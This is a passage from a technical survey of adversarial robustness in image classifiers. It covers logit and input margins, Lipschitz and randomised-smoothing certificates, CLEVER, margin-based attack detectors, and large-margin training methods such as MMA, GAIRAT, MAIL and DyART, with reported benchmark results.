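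An attacker with some budget left can push the image much deeper into the wrong class. Kalita and Singh tested this on 14 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with untargeted PGD, using the highest class probability to tell unaltered images from attacked ones. AUROC was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At the largest budget, a random attacked image therefore had a higher top probability than a random unaltered one about 98% of the time.

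High confidence may correctly indicate that a prediction is stable even when an attack has made it wrong, because an attacked image deep inside the wrong class may be hard to move out of it. A margin can only show how easily the current prediction would change, not whether an attacker has already changed it.

Checking whether the prediction survived the six mild changes worked better, with AUROCs of 0.829, 0.800 and 0.726 at the three budgets. The researchers then added stability under the same changes to the attack's objective on four of the networks. With a moderate weight on stability at 8/255, the attack still succeeded on 86% of images, and the check's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. With a heavy weight, the AUROC fell to 0.05, but only 9% of attacks succeeded. The moderate weight is the greater threat because most attacks still succeed and the check detects them less reliably.

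### What a test for a chosen class would need

Ngnawé and colleagues' evidence concerns untargeted vulnerability. They compared the logit margin with the distance to the nearest error, whichever class that was.

A target-specific version would compare the pairwise margin with the targeted distance. For a fixed target t, the two should put any pair of images in the same order:

d_t(x₁) ≤ d_t(x₂) exactly when z_y(x₁) − z_t(x₁) ≤ z_y(x₂) − z_t(x₂)

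where y is each image's own source class. The theorem carries over, because its proof uses only the order of two numbers per image. A threshold on the pairwise margin would then separate the images that an attacker can turn into class t from those that an attacker can't.

A model can rank images correctly by logit margin and still fail this test. Suppose all decision boundaries are flat and no third class lies between the image and the target class. The "bicycle" column shows the attacker's target.

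| Image | Logit margin | Input margin | Pairwise margin to "bicycle" | Speed | Distance to "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Image 1 is closer to an error, as expected from its smaller logit margin. But image 2 is closer to "bicycle", even though its pairwise margin is larger. A third class that outscored the target would add more errors.

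The measurements would also take far more work. A researcher would need a separate attack for each wrong class of each image, which means 90,000 attacks for the CIFAR-10 test set and 990,000 for CIFAR-100. FAB saves any image whose label has changed, so it would have to be modified to save only images that the model assigns to class t. The researcher should compare the pairwise margin with the ordinary logit margin, because the pairwise margin might add little information if images near one boundary tend to be near all of them.

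No published study appears to have tested pairwise margins in this way. The closest evidence comes from Melamed and colleagues, whose attack MALT sometimes succeeded on targets that ranked far down by logit, so the logit gap alone can miss easy targets. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define a risk for each pair of source and target classes as the probability that an attack can succeed on an image drawn from the source class, but this gives every image in the class the same value.

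### Predicting how long an attack will take

In *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, Xu, Wang and Lu (2026) predict difficulty for a different but equally specific goal, making an object detector miss a person in a street scene. Their margin is the log of the detector's confidence in the person minus the log of its detection threshold, and the attack succeeds when this margin falls below zero.

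Their estimate, Quad-CLEVER, adds curvature to the linear distance formula. Let g be the margin, b the length of its gradient and κ its curvature in the direction in which it falls fastest. After a change of length r, the margin is about g − br + ½κr², which first reaches zero at

r = 2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg))

This fixes the errors in the earlier single-pixel examples. The linear estimate was 0.75 for the gap 3 − 4s + s² and 1.5 for the gap 3 − 2s − s². The new formula gives 6/(4 + 2) = 1 and 6/(2 + 4) = 1, both exact because the gaps are quadratic. On a deep network, it can still fail if the curvature changes along the way.

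Xu and colleagues compared the estimate with the number of steps an attack took to first succeed. On two sets of street images, Spearman's rank correlation was 0.975 and 0.922 for PGD, and 0.607 and 0.701 for TOG, an attack designed for object detectors. These values aren't directly comparable with Kendall's τ. The number of steps also isn't the same as distance, although PGD's fixed step size probably makes the two closely related.

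Giving more steps to images with higher estimates also let PGD reach the same success rate with about 11 fewer steps per image on one of the image sets. This is good evidence that margin, gradient and curvature together can predict difficulty. But the researchers don't compare the full estimate with the margin alone, so we can't tell how much each part contributes. The experiment also avoids the main difficulty of targeted attacks on classifiers, because the attack only has to make the person disappear and no third class can interfere.

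### Same distance, different kind

Two images can have equal input margins for different reasons. According to a 2019 theory that Crawford and colleagues build on, many attacks work by changing non-robust features. These are patterns that help predict the class of real images but that a tiny change can add or remove. An attack that makes a classifier label a dog as an airplane might add faint patterns that are more common in photographs of airplanes, even though people don't notice them.

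Crawford and colleagues repeated an experiment that supports this theory. They used targeted PGD to alter CIFAR-10 images so that a classifier would assign them to randomly chosen classes, then trained a new network on the altered images with those classes as labels. Nearly all these labels would look wrong to a person. The new network still classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the attack must have added patterns that are useful for recognising real images.

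Other attacks seem to exploit flaws specific to one network, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs. They made a second set of altered images designed not to affect other copies of the network. A network trained on these, again with random targets as labels, scored only 11.3%. After small flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, ordinary PGD images kept their target label 95.1% of the time, whereas the images designed to affect only one network kept it 3.9% of the time and usually returned to their true label.

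To tell the two kinds apart in ordinary attacks, the researchers trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. They measured how much the copies' average prediction changed between the original and altered images, then divided this by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A value near 0 means the copies' predictions barely changed, which suggests a bug. A value near 1 means the copies also tend to assign the altered image to a different class.

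The table shows the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10. The attacks used a targeted loss, but any change of label counted as a success.

| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Bugs were common at small budgets, but features became more common than bugs as the budget grew. The cut-off of 0.10 is somewhat arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between bugs and features. The measure also treats anything the copies share as a feature of the data, although networks with the same architecture and training could share a flaw.

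An input margin measures how far an image is from the decision boundary, but not whether the change that crosses it exploits a bug or alters features. Bugs and features help explain why the boundary is there, so that explanation is compatible with the one based on margins. If an attacker can use either kind of change, the input margin is the smaller of the distance to the nearest bug and the distance to the nearest change of features.

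Crawford and colleagues' results with sharpness-aware minimisation are consistent with this. The method trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, it raised the network's accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs among successful attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. The average L2 change needed to alter features stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

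## What can a margin guarantee against every possible attack?

A failed attack doesn't show that an image is safe. To rule out every attack, including those nobody has invented yet, a defender needs a lower bound on the image's distance to the wrong class. A margin can provide this bound if there is a known limit on how fast any change to the image can shrink the margin.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) uses the word "certificate" for a radius within which a model's prediction provably stays the same. A certificate guarantees that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that mistakes an image of a dog for an airplane may have a large certified radius around that image.

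### The Lipschitz constant

A function h has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of images x and x',

|h(x) − h(x')| ≤ L‖x − x'‖

For a smooth function, the smallest valid L is the function's maximum rate of change, which is the largest dual norm of its gradient at any point.

Let L_t be the Lipschitz constant of the pairwise margin z_y − z_t. A change δ can reduce this margin by at most L_t‖δ‖, so class t can't overtake class y as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

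r_t = (z_y(x) − z_t(x)) / L_t

This is the linear distance formula with the speed at the image replaced by the highest speed anywhere. The replacement makes r_t a guaranteed lower bound on the targeted distance d_t(x) rather than an estimate of it.

A defender often knows only the Lipschitz constant L of the full logit vector. If an input change δ moves z_y by a and z_t by b, then a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖₂². The gap between the two logits changes by a − b, and |a − b| ≤ √2·√(a² + b²), with equality when the logits move equally far in opposite directions. The gap's constant L_t is therefore at most √2 times L.

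The stop-sign photo has a pairwise margin of 3.0 for "speed limit". If the classifier's Lipschitz constant L is 1, no L2 change shorter than 3/√2 = 2.12 can make it predict "speed limit". For "yield", with a margin of 1.5, the radius is 1.06. Brau and colleagues also give the formula for other norms. Under an L-infinity budget, the margin is divided by 2 instead of √2, because one logit can rise by the full amount while the other falls by just as much.

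### A certified radius for each target

The usual certificate covers any error, so it is the smallest r_t over all wrong classes. A defender who fears one particular mistake can use the radius for that class, which may be much larger. For the stop-sign photo, the guarantee is 1.06 against any error but 2.12 against "speed limit".

The four-class linear classifier from earlier shows how much depends on the constant. Its pairwise constants are 0.4, 2 and 1.41, while the constant of its whole logit vector is 2.29.

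| Target | Gap to A | Certified radius, pairwise constants | Certified radius, one constant for all logits | True targeted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 2.12 | 0.93 | 2.24 |

All six radii are valid, but using a single constant reduces the usual certificate from 1 to 0.31. It also makes B look like the nearest class, because dividing every gap by the same number keeps the gaps in the same order. Even the pairwise radius for D is smaller than the true distance, because D's score must also exceed C's.

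### Local constants

The margin's greatest rate of change over all inputs may be much higher than its greatest rate near the image. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) therefore uses a local constant L_t(R), the greatest gradient length of the pairwise margin within a distance R of the image. The guarantee for class t is the smaller of (z_y − z_t)/L_t(R) and R. It can't exceed R because L_t(R) doesn't bound the rate of change beyond that distance. The paper takes the minimum over all wrong classes and chooses the R that makes the resulting guarantee largest.

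For example, the single-pixel gap 3 − 2s − s² closes at a distance of s = 1, which the linear formula overestimated as 1.5. Within a distance R of the starting point, the gap's speed is at most 2 + 2R. The guarantee is largest when 3/(2 + 2R) equals R, at R = 0.82. This is below the true distance of 1, as a guarantee should be. A global constant would certify nothing here because the speed grows without limit as s increases.

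Hein and Andriushchenko worked out the local bound for networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the guarantees from global constants were on average 13% to 69% as large as those from local ones, depending on the images and the training method. They expected global constants to be too coarse for deep networks.

They also argue that a good classifier should have a large global constant, because its scores should be nearly flat within each class and change sharply between classes. But a classifier can have the same boundaries without such sharp changes. With two classes, the score could be the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has a constant of 1, and its certificate equals the input margin. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to approximate such a score.

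### Why ordinary networks get tiny certificates

In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the √2 bound and applied it to deeper networks. They bounded the constant of each layer and multiplied the results, which is valid because a layer can stretch a change by at most its constant. They also gave a separate bound for each class. If the layers before the last have a combined constant L_sub, then L_t is at most L_sub‖w_y − w_t‖₂, where w_y and w_t are the weight vectors of the two classes.

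The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the network's true constant, because the direction one layer stretches most may be a direction the next layer shrinks. Suppose one layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the next multiplies x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 10. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 100.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this loss on a small network for images of 28 by 28 pixels. With ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012, enough to cover a change of one brightness step in nine pixels. DeepFool needed a median change of 0.97 to fool the same network. The researchers estimated how much each simplification contributed to the difference:

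| Source of the difference | Ordinary training | Training for larger certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer constants instead of the true global constant | 39.9 times | 1.42 times |
| Global constant instead of a local one | 1.13 times | 1.02 times |
| Local bound instead of the distance DeepFool found | 1.82 times | 1.15 times |

Multiplying the layers' constants, rather than using a global constant, caused most of the loss on the ordinary network. The split is approximate because the researchers used the largest gradients they could find in place of the true constants. Training for larger certificates raised the median certified radius to 1.02. After this training, more than half of the test images were provably safe from changes larger than those that typically fooled the ordinary network.

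A better bound can't produce a large certificate for a network whose scores really do change fast. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a logit margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 to the image reduces that margin to zero. Any valid constant for the margin must therefore be at least 146, so no certificate for the image can exceed 0.07. On the same image, a network built to have a small constant has a certified radius of 0.24. Standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite global constant.

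### Networks with a known constant

A defender can avoid the problem by building every layer so that it never enlarges a change in its input. For a linear layer, this means keeping the largest singular value of its weight matrix at or below 1. The product of the layers' constants is then at most 1, and a single forward pass gives the certificate, which is the logit margin divided by √2.

Researchers compare such networks by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. The true robust accuracy at that radius lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under an attack. *LipNeXt* (January 2026) reports the strongest results on nearly every measure for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The table gives certified accuracy at three L2 radii for some of the earlier models it surpassed.

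| Images | Earlier model | Unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL Large | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL X-Large | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL X-Large | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet (2025) | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |

The one exception was CIFAR-10 at 108/255, where LipNeXt did not beat AOL's 49.0%. That radius is an L2 change of 0.42, about two and a half times the average change Carlini and Wagner used to reach the easiest wrong class on their ordinary CIFAR-10 network. But networks with these guarantees are still less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, which exceed 90%. Making LipNeXt larger and adding generated training images kept improving its accuracy on unaltered images but lowered its certified accuracy.

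The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and a correct constant. The power method, a common way to calculate a layer's largest singular value, approaches that value from below. If it stops early, the constant is too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 demonstration by Tobler, Syeda and Murray against the reference program for one certification method. The program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial examples within that radius. Methods that approach the singular value from above avoid this error.

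### CLEVER estimates the constant

For large ordinary networks, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate the local constant by sampling. Their score, CLEVER, takes these steps for a target class t:

1. Draw batches of random images within a distance R of the original.
2. Calculate the gradient length of z_y − z_t at each one, and keep the largest value from each batch.
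3. Fit these largest values to a distribution with an upper limit, using extreme value theory, and take the limit as the estimate of L_t(R).
4. Divide the pairwise margin by this estimate, and cap the result at R.

The third step is there because the largest gradient in a sample can't exceed the true maximum and is usually smaller, and dividing by too small a constant would make the radius too large. The untargeted score is the smallest targeted score over all wrong classes, so it takes 999 estimates for an ImageNet image, while a targeted score takes one.

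Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that an estimated lower bound is not guaranteed to be a true lower bound. His counterexample rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels before the image enters a vulnerable network. The network works almost as before, but its output now changes only in jumps, when a pixel's rounded value changes, so the gradient is zero at nearly every random point. CLEVER therefore treats the network as constant and gives the image the highest possible score.

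Weng and colleagues designed CLEVER only for functions that have a Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps doesn't, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep but continuous ramp. A defender can make the chance of sampling a ramp as small as desired by making the ramps narrow enough. Images with many pixels require extremely narrow ramps, because a single pixel on a ramp produces a nonzero gradient. A true Lipschitz bound would still be valid for this network, but the steep ramps would make the constant enormous and the certificate close to zero.

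This can also happen without a deliberately built staircase. Goodfellow points out that ordinary units can saturate until the computer rounds their gradients to zero, and CLEVER's output doesn't show when this has happened. Multiplying all the logits by 100, which interfered with attacks based on cross-entropy, doesn't by itself affect CLEVER, because the gap and its gradients grow by the same factor.

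Later in 2018, Weng, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *On Extensions of CLEVER* to replace non-differentiable steps with smooth approximations when calculating gradients, and tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. The method handles a rounding step that the tester knows about, but a tester who doesn't know why the gradients vanish can't choose the right replacement. A high score may therefore still mean either that the network is robust or that the sampling missed its steepest parts, which was Goodfellow's main objection.

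### Randomised smoothing

Another approach turns any classifier into a function with a known Lipschitz constant, without changing the classifier's weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and have the classifier label each one. The smoothed classifier predicts the most common label. Let p_k be the probability that a noisy copy receives label k.

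These probabilities become useful scores after a transformation. The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.05 into −1.64. The score Φ⁻¹(p_k) has an L2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier. Two such scores can move in opposite directions at full speed, so their gap has a constant of at most 2/σ. Dividing the gap by this constant gives the radius within which class t can't overtake class y:

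r_t = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_t))

Brau and colleagues use this derivation to show that randomised smoothing is also a margin certificate. For σ = 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.9, the radii are:

| Probability of the target class | Transformed probability | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | −1.64 | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | −3.09 | 1.09 |

If the runner-up has a probability of 0.05, the usual certificate guarantees that the predicted class won't change within a radius of 0.73, but a class with a probability of 0.001 can't win within a radius of 1.09.

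The formula is exact when the base classifier has two classes and a flat boundary. If the image is a distance d from the boundary, the noise leaves it on the correct side with probability Φ(d/σ). The transformed probabilities are d/σ and −d/σ, so the radius is d.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one. The true probabilities are unknown, so a defender has to estimate them by sampling, and the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Certifying a larger radius against an unlikely target takes more samples. Even if no noisy copy receives the target label, the defender needs about 3,000 copies to conclude with 95% confidence that the label's probability is below 0.001.

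*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (April 2026) reduces this computation by treating the network as linear near the image and calculating how the noise passes through it. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the method reached higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and was nearly ten times as fast.

### Small margins as a sign of an attack

A Lipschitz constant also limits how far an attack can push an image into the wrong class. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) uses this limit to detect attacked images.

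Suppose an attack with an L2 budget of ε changes the prediction from y to t. The gap z_y − z_t can fall by at most √2Lε in total, and the attack has to spend part of that fall on closing the original margin. The target's lead on the altered image is therefore at most

√2Lε − (z_y(x) − z_t(x))

With L = 1 and a budget of 2.5, the margin can fall by at most 3.54. An attack on the stop-sign photo could therefore put "yield" up to 2.04 ahead of "stop", but "speed limit" only up to 0.54 ahead. The largest margin a successful attack can reach is smaller for targets that are harder to reach.

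A detector doesn't have the original image, so it must allow for an original margin close to zero. It therefore flags every image with a logit margin below √2Lε. This catches every successful attack within the budget, but also flags unaltered images with small margins. On SortNet, a CIFAR-10 network with a known Lipschitz constant, the false-alarm rate was 10.5% at a budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 58.5% at 0.5.

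Zhang and colleagues compare this with flagging images whose certified radius is below ε, which gave false-alarm rates of 22.0%, 59.0% and 86.0%. But the certified radius is the margin divided by √2L, so the two rules are identical under the paper's formulas. The difference in false-alarm rates must come from the constants or the test set-up, not from the new bound.

For ordinary networks, the researchers replace L with an estimate L' based on the image the detector receives, z. The detector runs its own ten-step attack on z within the budget, which produces a second image, z'. If q is the margin of the class predicted on z, the first version of the detector calculates

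L' = (q(z) − q(z')) / (√2ε)

and flags z if q(z) + q(z') ≤ √2L'ε. Substituting the first formula into the second leaves only q(z') ≤ 0. The detector therefore flags an image exactly when its own attack can remove the predicted class's lead. This is a sensible test, because an attacked image always has a differently labelled image within the budget, namely the original. But the detector's search has to find such an image, and a search can fail.

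The second version also moves the image deeper into its predicted class and measures the margin there. The table shows its results on VGG-16, a CIFAR-10 network. When the network had ordinary training, this version flagged every successful attack in the main tests.

| L2 budget | Certified share of attacks | False alarms, ordinary training | False alarms, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 62.4% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
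| 0.1 | 75.0% | 29.9% | 7.6% |
| 0.3 | 80.4% | 75.8% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 78.8% | 93.6% | 32.2% |

Zhang and colleagues report a certified share of 62% to 82% across both versions, although the first version reached 83.4% at one budget. An attack counts as certified if the detector flags it and L' is large enough for the proof to apply to that pair of original and altered images. Checking this requires the original image, so a deployed detector can't identify which of its rejections are certified.

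The certified share also depends on the attack. When the researchers attacked VGG-16 by maximising the wrong class's margin, the second version still flagged every successful attack, but its certified share fell to between 5% and 30.5%. Using the largest of several estimates of L' raised the share to between 67.5% and 99%. If the constant is known rather than estimated, the guarantee covers every attack within the budget without anyone having to run the attacks first.

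Adversarial training reduced false alarms because the detector's own attack could then change the labels of fewer unaltered images. At a budget of 0.5, the detector wrongly rejected 32.2% of unaltered images, down from 93.6%, and still caught more than 99% of attacks.

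## Do models trained for larger margins resist attacks better?

Adversarial training moves decision boundaries away from images indirectly, by lowering the loss on attacked images. Several other methods are designed to enlarge the margins themselves. Training models with these methods is a more direct test of the margin-based view than measuring correlations, because if small margins make images vulnerable, enlarging them should make attacks fail more often.

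Larger input margins make a model more resistant by definition, since an image is safe at any attack budget smaller than its input margin. But training methods can't calculate input margins exactly, so they use estimates, and training may increase the estimated margin without moving the decision boundary.

### Larger logits, same boundaries

Ordinary training already enlarges logit margins because doing so lowers the loss. For example, doubling the stop-sign photo's logits lowers its cross-entropy from 0.24 to 0.05 without moving any decision boundary.

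In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) therefore try to enlarge the input margin instead. This margin grows only if training widens the gap between two logits by a larger factor than it increases the rate at which an attacker can close that gap by changing the input.

### The large-margin loss

Elsayed and colleagues put the linear distance formula into the training loss. Each wrong class k adds a penalty of max(0, γ − e_k), where e_k is the image's estimated distance to the boundary between k and the correct class, and γ is the distance the trainer wants. If class k outscores the correct class, e_k is negative and the penalty exceeds γ. The loss is the sum or maximum of the penalties for all wrong classes, plus a small amount of cross-entropy.

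In the four-class example, the estimated L2 distances were 2.5 for B, 1 for C and 2.12 for D. With γ = 2.5, the runner-up, B, has no penalty, while C has a penalty of 1.5 and D has a penalty of 0.38. Summing the penalties pushes both C and D away, while taking the maximum pushes only C away.

Computing the exact gradient of this loss would require second derivatives of the network. To avoid them, Elsayed and colleagues treat the speed in the distance formula as a constant when they update the weights, and measure it again at the next step. This shortcut brings back the scaling problem, because with the speed held constant, doubling every logit appears to double the distance. They found that the shortcut made little difference to accuracy, but they checked this only on MNIST.

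They trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method and its iterated version. On ImageNet, the single-step attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 left an ordinary Inception network with 33% accuracy and the large-margin one with 44%. On MNIST, attacks built on one ordinary network left another with 67% accuracy and the best large-margin network with 90%.

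These attacks were too weak to show that the input margins had grown. Carlini and Wagner had made an ordinary Inception v3 predict even the hardest ImageNet target classes with an average change of 0.01, a tenth of the 0.1 allowed here, so an attack that leaves an ordinary network with 33% accuracy at that limit is missing many adversarial images.

### A separate budget for each image

Ding and colleagues designed MMA (max-margin adversarial) training to work with the boundary itself. For correctly classified images, it aims to minimise

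max(0, d_max − d(x))

where d(x) is the input margin and d_max is a limit beyond which the method stops pushing. For misclassified images, it uses ordinary cross-entropy.

Because d(x) is the result of a search, it isn't obvious how changing the weights would change it. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at the nearest adversarial image increases the margin, if the training step is small enough. In practice, the method runs PGD, searches along the resulting direction for the point where the label changes, and trains on that point. Each image therefore has its own perturbation budget, which changes as the network learns.

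By the same analysis, adversarial training with a fixed budget enlarges an image's margin if the budget equals that margin. If the budget is smaller, training raises a lower bound on the margin. If it is larger, training raises only an upper bound, so the margin may not grow. For example, if the boundary is 4/255 away and training uses a budget of 8/255, the update lowers the loss on the perturbed image 8/255 away, but the boundary could stay where it is or move closer.

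Two experiments fit this account. In the first, adversarial training at 24/255 failed completely, with about 10% accuracy even on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. When the researchers instead raised the budget gradually over 50 passes through the data, the network reached 58.36% accuracy on unaltered images and 41.13% on images attacked at 8/255. In the second, they tracked the L2 margins of 500 training images. After adversarial training with a budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training.

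The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a combination of PGD attacks, some of them built on other models.

| Training | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| MMA, limit of 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 4.77% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 3.57% |

MMA training helped most at large attack budgets. At a budget of 8/255, it was less than a point ahead of ordinary adversarial training and well behind TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's predictions on the original and altered images.

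### Weighting images by their estimated margin

A simpler idea is to keep the fixed budget but give vulnerable images more weight in the loss. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, argue that even large networks can't fit all their attacked training images, so they should spend their capacity on images near a boundary. Their method, GAIRAT, estimates an image's margin by κ, the number of PGD steps that fail before the label changes, out of a maximum of K. The weight is

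½(1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K)))

With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that flips after four steps gets a weight of 0.88, one that flips after six gets 0.12, and one that never flips gets almost nothing.

GAIRAT raised a wide residual network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, with perturbations of up to about 8/255, from 51.96% to 57.81%. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only about one percentage point.

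In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) object that the step count takes only a few values and depends on the path of the attack. In one of their examples, PGD got stuck and failed to change the label in 50 steps, so the image looked safe, but an improved version of PGD changed the label after about 15. They replace the count with a probabilistic margin, which is the source class's probability minus the highest other probability, usually measured on the attacked image. Each image's weight is a sigmoid function of this margin and falls as the margin rises.

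Their method, MAIL, has two versions, which differ greatly in how much the margin affects an image's weight. MAIL-AT, which builds on ordinary adversarial training, gives an attacked image with a margin of −0.5 about 75 times the weight of one exactly on the boundary. MAIL-TRADES gives it only about 1.5 times the weight.

### What stronger attacks found

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, attacked a GAIRAT network again, but multiplied its logits by 10 before calculating the attack's loss. Accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 53.76% to 43.89%. An ordinary adversarially trained network's lowest accuracy was 46.73%, without rescaling, so GAIRAT went from about seven points ahead to about three points behind.

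Rescaling probably helped because larger logits concentrate the cross-entropy gradient on the strongest wrong class.

Wang and colleagues' own results show the same problem. GAIRAT's accuracy fell from 58.74% under PGD to 40.30% under AutoAttack, and MAIL-AT's fell from 58.86% to 47.10%. The accuracy of ordinary adversarial training fell only from 49.43% to 48.46%. MAIL-TRADES, which uses milder weights, reached 53.90% under AutoAttack, half a point above plain TRADES.

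In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the logit margins of attacked training images. After ordinary adversarial training, the images formed two groups, one with large margins and one with small margins. After GAIRAT, MAIL or MMA training, they formed a single group with margins close to zero. These three methods had reduced the margins of the easy images without raising those of the hard ones.

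A simplified model explains why extra weight achieves so little. If training could move an image's logits directly, the logit margin under cross-entropy with weight w would eventually grow like log(wt), where t is training time. Since log(wt) = log w + log t, multiplying the weight by ten adds about 2.3 to the margin but doesn't make it grow faster afterwards.

Kanai and colleagues instead switch to a different loss for the images with the smallest logit margins. This one-vs-the-rest loss treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question:

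log(1 + exp(−z_y)) + sum over k ≠ y of log(1 + exp(z_k))

In the simplified model, the margin then grows twice as fast, like 2 log t. In actual adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using this loss for every image produced logit margins 1.87 times as large as those from cross-entropy.

Robust accuracy improved far less. The combined method, SOVR, reached 53.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.9% for ordinary adversarial training. On a smaller network, using the new loss for more of the training images kept raising their margins, but robust accuracy on test images peaked when 40% of the training images used it. Beyond that, the network overfitted. Larger logit margins on training images therefore don't ensure larger input margins on new images.

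### Measuring how the boundary moves

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, ask whether a training step moves the boundary toward an image or away from it. Let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to the image and m the logit margin. The boundary's speed is

(rate at which training raises m at x̂) / ‖∇m(x̂)‖

If a training step raises m at x̂ by 0.1, and m changes there by 5 per unit of image change, the boundary moves about 0.02 away from the image. Scaling up the logits doesn't count as progress by this measure, because the logit margin at x̂ is zero and stays zero when scaled.

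The researchers applied one step of adversarial training to each of two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks. The decision boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the images with margins below 8/255 on one network and 29.4% on the other, even though the step used those images.

Their method, DyART, adds a penalty to cross-entropy that depends on the input margin R:

exp(−αR)/α if R is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise

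The penalty falls more steeply at small margins, so images with small margins should get priority in training. With the settings for the main CIFAR-10 results (α = 3 and a threshold of 16/255), however, the penalty is only about 1.2 times as steep for an image on the boundary as for one at the threshold. In a separate test, accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 49.65% with α = 0, which removes the priority, and 50.03% with α = 8. The priority therefore added little robustness at this budget, though accuracy on unaltered images was 1.8 points higher with α = 8.

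DyART saves time by merging all the wrong classes into one smoothed score and measuring the distance to a single "soft" boundary. This distance is never larger than the true input margin. Training that increases this distance can make the logit margin a poor guide to vulnerability, as it was for one DyART model and one MMA model.

The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from three comparisons, all using wide residual networks on CIFAR-10. Settings differ between the columns, so only figures in the same column are directly comparable.

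| Training | Wang and colleagues | Kanai and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 48.46% | 51.9% | 53.20% |
| TRADES | 53.40% | 52.9% | 54.28% |
| GAIRAT | 40.30% | 41.8% | 38.16% |
| MAIL-AT | 47.10% | 43.3% | – |
| MAIL-TRADES | 53.90% | – | 50.14% |
| MMA | – | 43.1% | 44.02% |
| SOVR | – | 53.1% | – |
| DyART | – | – | 54.69% |

GAIRAT and MMA did worse than ordinary adversarial training in every comparison that included them, and MAIL-TRADES lost its small lead over TRADES when Xu and colleagues tested it. DyART beat ordinary adversarial training by 1.5 points, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered images. It beat TRADES by only 0.4 points at this budget and did worse than TRADES at 12/255 and 16/255, but it was 2.6 points more accurate on unaltered images.

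### Which part of the method helps?

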